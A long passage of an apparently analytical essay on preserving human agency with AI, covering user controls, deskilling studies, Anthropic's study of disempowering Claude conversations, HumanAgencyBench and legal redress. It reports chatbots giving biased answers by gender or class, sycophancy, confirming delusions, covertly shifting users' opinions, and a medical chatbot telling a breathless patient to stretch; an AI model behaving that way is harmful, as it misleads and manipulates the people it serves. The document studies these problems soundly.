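Nearly half the participants also used the controls to look for bias. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and after he set his social class to low, the chatbot planned only eight days. Three found that answers became more detailed when they set the gender to male. These are individual observations from a small, highly educated group, so they don't measure how often the model treats people differently. They do show that users found things with the controls that the chatbot's answers alone would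 not have revealed.

Five participants described seeing the chatbot's assumptions about them as uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. One pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to mark themselves as poor. Participants nevertheless rated their wish to see the assumptions at 6.1 out of 7.

Researchers have also used similar methods to change a model's character. In 2024, Anthropic amplified an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of its chatbot Claude and let the public talk to it. The chatbot brought up the bridge in almost every reply. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found directions inside two small models that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Subtracting the sycophancy direction while a model wrote made it less sycophantic, but strong steering of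 this type also made it worse at general-knowledge questions.

A dial for sycophancy would help someone who wants honest criticism of a business plan. But developers mostly control these dials, and ordinary users have to ask for criticism in words. A public dial would also let people turn flattery up, and people eager to hear that their plan is brilliant may be the ones who most need criticism.

### Who does the work

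All these controls require people to notice a problem, find the right setting and check whether it helped. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that, according to platforms, at most a few percent of users use any control beyond choosing whom to follow. If 3 percent of users use YouTube's most effective control and it prevents 43 percent of their unwanted recommendations, it prevents about 1.3 percent of unwanted recommendations overall. A change to the default that prevented 10 percent for everyone would have a much larger effect.

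Controls can also shift blame onto users. In *The Illusion of Control*, people often held themselves responsible when a feed did not match their expectations, even if the slider worked at random. A company that offers many settings can encourage this by telling dissatisfied users that they should have adjusted the settings.

Companies are partly responsible for the low use of these controls. TikTok puts "Not Interested" in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video. In Mozilla's experiment, people with the one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for people who had only YouTube's own controls. That difference could have been due to chance, because a few people gave enormous amounts of feedback, but among those who gave less, the rate rose from 23 to 50, a statistically significant increase. Still, some people won't use controls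 even when they are easy to reach. In the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, the slider was always on the screen, but only about 30 percent of the people who had one touched it.

Better defaults help people who never change their settings. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) found in *Am I in Control?* that small changes to TikTok's feed design can support people's sense of agency. Participants liked a feed divided into pages best, although its measured effects were subtler than those of other changes. A company that earns money from viewing time has little reason to choose such a default, so a regulator might have to require it.

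Even a well-meant default will not suit everyone. The man whom the chatbot took for a woman would have welcomed clothing advice based on stereotypes about men. Controls are a good way to accommodate preferences like his, and the choices people make with them can also improve the default. If many people who open the settings block betting videos, the platform has a reason to show fewer of these videos to users who have never changed their settings.

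User controls are a poor remedy for faults that users should not have to correct. In the dashboard study, one woman got better answers after telling the chatbot she was a man, and said it made her sad that the right settings "didn't actually match my profile". The change improved only her own conversation, so another woman who asked the same question would still get the worse answer.

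## Keeping and building people's ability to decide for themselves

The woman who got better answers by posing as a man noticed the difference because she could tell a good answer from a poor one. Someone who cannot judge an answer has much less use for a setting, an appeal or an explanation. This suggests an argument that explanation and contestation cannot protect agency on their own:

1. Explanation and contestation respond to single outputs.
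2. Both presuppose a person who is able to judge those outputs.
3. Neither maintains that ability, and the systems they accompany may weaken it.
4. Explanation and contestation are therefore not enough to protect people's agency over time.

Explanations and challenges can address either a single output or the rule behind many. A loan applicant usually learns why the lender refused one loan and appeals that refusal. But a lender that justifies its rule explains thousands of decisions at once, and drivers who sue over a pay formula contest every fare it sets.

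Transparency and contestability both depend on people's judgement, but more on that of users than of decision subjects. An applicant needs no training in credit risk to see that a recorded debt of 8,000 euros should be 6,000, and an adviser can help with harder questions. A doctor using a diagnostic aid is supposed to be the expert, and if she cannot tell that the aid is wrong, the patient probably can't either. Decision subjects still depend on the competence of whoever hears their appeal. If the small lender's loan officers have followed the score for ten years, they may no longer be able to judge how a family loan affects repayment.

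*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that users do not control what an AI does just by having the final choice of whether to use what it has made. The evidence so far on whether people's ability to judge declines varies with the task and with how they use AI.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

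The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal. The study was not randomised, so the season, a different mix of patients or some other trend could explain part of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

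A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent with the software and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software and was 36.3 percent afterwards. The difference between the first and last rates almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

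The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error extends from about 23 percent, which would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one, to about 31 percent, which would be a rise. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group also gained more than a year of ordinary experience during the trial, which could have hidden a decline.

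Some evidence suggests that beginners benefit from training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with detection software did better in later independent colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could easily account for the result.

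### Answers on request

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which American adults worked on fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the researchers had loaded the solutions into it, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. After 12 problems the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had started with the chatbot solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked unaided throughout. They also skipped more (20 percent compared with 11).

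Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. The test removed 43 of 163 people from the unaided group and only 6 of 191 from the chatbot group. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a test taken before anyone had access to the chatbot. The gap in correct answers shrank to about 6 percentage points (71 percent versus 77), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

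How people used the chatbot seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the unaided group. The three groups had done similarly well on the first test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

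Two other studies have the same limitation, as they found associations but could not establish cause. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's later skill was more closely associated with how much they had reasoned for themselves than with how often they had asked for help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that users who stayed mentally involved did better afterwards.

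It is easy to misread such results as proof that people lost a skill. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a measure that makes the comparison explicit. It concerns checking claims found online, but the idea applies to other skills:

transfer effect = average later score after practice with AI − average later score after a comparison activity

Everyone takes the test without AI, on new cases and after a delay. Suppose the small lender trains three groups of loan officers and tests them a month later on 100 new applications. Officers who practised with AI judge 66 correctly, officers who practised alone judge 70, and officers who did not practise judge 60. The transfer effect is +6 compared with no practice and −4 compared with practising alone. Practising with AI taught the officers something, but less than practising alone would have.

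If the officers who practised with AI get 80 right with it and 66 without it, the difference is what Trattner calls the tool-removal cost. Despite its name, it measures how much the tool helps at that moment, so it can be large even if the officers have lost no skill.

Liu and colleagues compared practice with AI to practice without it and tested people immediately afterwards, so their experiments show that people who take answers miss out on practice, but not that the effect lasts. Evidence over longer periods is less secure. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. They estimate that students' homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell after they adopted AI, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how students who adopted AI at different times would otherwise have developed. Karny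 and colleagues found that people did better on a decision-making task with AI, and afterwards did neither better nor worse than before.

### What people hand over to Claude

Deciding for oneself takes more than skill at a task. When people ask chatbots whether a partner is treating them badly or what to write to an estranged parent, the answer depends partly on what the person asking cares about.

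In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell them that the forest is scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic growth above the wildlife they care about. Or, short of time, they might submit a comment written by the chatbot that does not express their view.

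Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated this potential in each conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting values or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 percent of those about software development.

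They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. In 0.018 percent, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret a message have little reason to go back to tell the chatbot.

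In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief were also rated above average. Ratings were below average only where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included regret. A company that trains a chatbot to win approval could therefore make these patterns more common. But Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged disempowering replies.

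The study doesn't establish whether people get worse at judging. Its definition covers what happens to a person in a situation, not their abilities, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to a new partner might be losing the ability to write their own, or picking up phrases they will later use without help. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months.

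### Scoring chatbots on support for agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots rather than their users. A language model wrote 500 messages for each of six situations, 25 models replied to them, and another language model graded the replies by deducting points for listed faults.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information the user left out | 24.2% |
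| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual value the user has stated | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as, say, a romantic partner | 33.0% |

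In one learning test, a statistics student asked for help understanding a puzzling result "without directly explaining it". Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full marks for asking a guiding question and suggesting an experiment with random data. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer outright and scored zero.

Scores did not rise steadily as models became more capable. The newest models asked far more clarifying questions, scoring between 62 and 81 percent. But Claude models' scores on social boundaries fell from about 90 percent in the 3.5 generation to between 12 and 24 percent in the next. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on respecting unusual values. The newest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025, so the scores do not describe the chatbots people use now.

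The benchmark also depends on contestable views about what supports agency. When 468 people graded some of the replies, they agreed only weakly with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the scores as a ranking or a target. A good score for encouraging learning means that a model behaved like a tutor in one reply, which doesn't show that a student would learn more from it.

### Designing work so that people stay competent

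Buijsman and colleagues think current AI explanations do too little to support people's competence, because experiments have not found that explanations help people reject wrong outputs or predict what a system will do. They propose changing how people and systems work together.

The main suggestion is to give people and AI separate roles. People find it hard to stay alert when their only job is to correct a system that is usually right, and they get little practice at doing the task themselves. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and a suspicion from either was enough to send the woman for further tests. This caught more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists and took less work. The radiologist still reads every image unaided, which should preserve the skill, though the reported benefits are in detection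 and efficiency, not skill.

The small lender could copy this by having a loan officer assess each file before seeing the score, then review the file again if the assessment and the score disagree. That would be expensive for small loans, but the lender could do it for a sample of them and for every appeal.

Where people have to check a system's work, Buijsman and colleagues want the system to provide "defeaters", information that gives a reason to doubt an output. One kind warns that a case is unlike the data the system learned from. A loan officer who sees that hardly any past borrowers had a debt without instalments might take more care with an applicant who owes their parents money on those terms. Another kind supports a different conclusion. The American system NarxCare predicts which patients may be addicted to opioids, and it can count painkillers bought for a pet towards that prediction.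 A note that a vet had prescribed them would remove the reason for suspicion.

However, a warning does not help someone who is afraid to act on it. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk being labelled overprescribers and even losing their licence. Buijsman and colleagues therefore treat the penalties around a system as part of its design.

Buijsman and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI, just as pilots have to practise without automation. People seldom need to practise mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and serious errors are easy to spot. The case for practice is stronger for risky tasks that people share with AI, and for beginners, who may otherwise never acquire the skill. Buijsman and colleagues know of no evidence yet on whether such training works for people who use AI.

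Practising a task will not reveal whether someone's values have changed. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that was biased for or against it. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards shifted towards the assistant's view. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 percent when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues suggest adding "positive friction", such as a pause that prompts people to reflect on what they value, but whether this protects anyone's values is untested.

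Explanations might improve people's competence more if they were designed to teach. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues that Trattner summarises, people recommended exercises with help from AI. Those who saw contrastive explanations, which compare one choice with another, did better without help immediately afterwards than those who saw reasons for only one choice. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse alone than students who had practised without AI, but a tutor designed to guide them step by step largely prevented this. These results are evidence against the claim that explanation cannot maintain the ability to judge, though neither shows a lasting gain.

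### Redress and acting together

In *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues (2022) base agency on redress instead of skill. They say people have active agency when they can intervene against a faulty or harmful decision and get it corrected, and passive agency when they can't. They want the law to give users of AI a right to contest or correct a decision quickly, similar to a buyer's right to return a broken radio.

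One of their examples also shows why redress depends on the system being competent. The company Nabla tested a medical chatbot that was not meant for real patients, and the chatbot advised a mock patient who was struggling to breathe to stretch. A patient who trusts such advice may not learn that it was wrong until it is too late to complain.

Still, a right can be valuable to people who could not use it alone. *AI Shifting the Dynamics of Agency* (Korkman and St. Gray, 2026), which reports on discussions among researchers who study customers and users, compares a right to overturn an AI's decision to the right to repair a device, which can give people agency even if they don't know how to repair it. Someone else can do the repair, just as an adviser or a union can bring a complaint for someone.

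The 171 French drivers whose complaints led to the fines against Uber acted together through a human rights organisation. According to the regulator, Uber has since stopped the violations.

The drivers' complaint was about how Uber treated drivers in general, so it was not limited to challenging single outputs. The drivers also did not each have to understand data protection law. One blocked driver might blame bad luck, but 171 similar accounts suggest a general practice. An organisation can also keep what it learns and use it to help the next driver.

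But the drivers only got Uber to stop doing something, and gained no say in how it would detect fraud from then on. Workers, patients or residents who help to set a rule can object before it harms anyone, provided the organisation has to act on what they say. If a group leaves everything to its lawyers, most members may be no better at judging a decision than before.

### Who decides that people should be more capable

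Any proposal to preserve people's skills can look paternalistic. Someone who wants to halve a recipe may not want to practise fractions, and can reasonably say that their skill at fractions is none of the chatbot maker's business. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores. For example, an experienced user may know that a question is ambiguous and still want an immediate answer.

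The objection is weak where other people depend on the skill. A hospital that makes its doctors practise without AI protects patients, and a lender that trains its loan officers protects applicants. The objection is also weak where users have asked for help with learning. The student in the benchmark wanted guidance without the answer, so a chatbot that gave the answer didn't do what the student asked.

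Many people who use AI heavily have mixed feelings about it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand dependence on AI, participants saw losing abilities as central to dependence, but they also valued the time that chatbots saved them. Their concern does not entitle a company to restrict anyone, but it does mean that users themselves, and not only experts, want people to stay capable.

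The hard case is an adult who prefers convenience in their own affairs. Sharma and colleagues do not consider deference or the loss of a skill disempowering in itself. A sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing they need to see the world accurately or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations could reflect a lasting human wish to defer rather than a mistake about what is good for people.

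According to *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), relying on AI can preserve autonomy if the user freely chooses or endorses the guidance, directs it with their own goals, and evaluates the result before adopting it. Evaluating the result takes some competence, which is a reason to protect people's ability to notice bad advice, but not a reason to make everyone practise every skill.

People also need to know what they may give up for convenience. The participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments knew they would have the chatbot for only some of the problems, but not when they would lose it. A student who knows the date of a closed-book exam can prepare by asking a chatbot for hints.

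Chatbot makers cannot avoid influencing this choice, because a chatbot needs a default way of answering questions and most people never change their settings. Giving the full answer by default suits the person with the recipe, while hints may suit the student. A chatbot could ask the student once which they prefer, and still give the full answer whenever the student asks for it.
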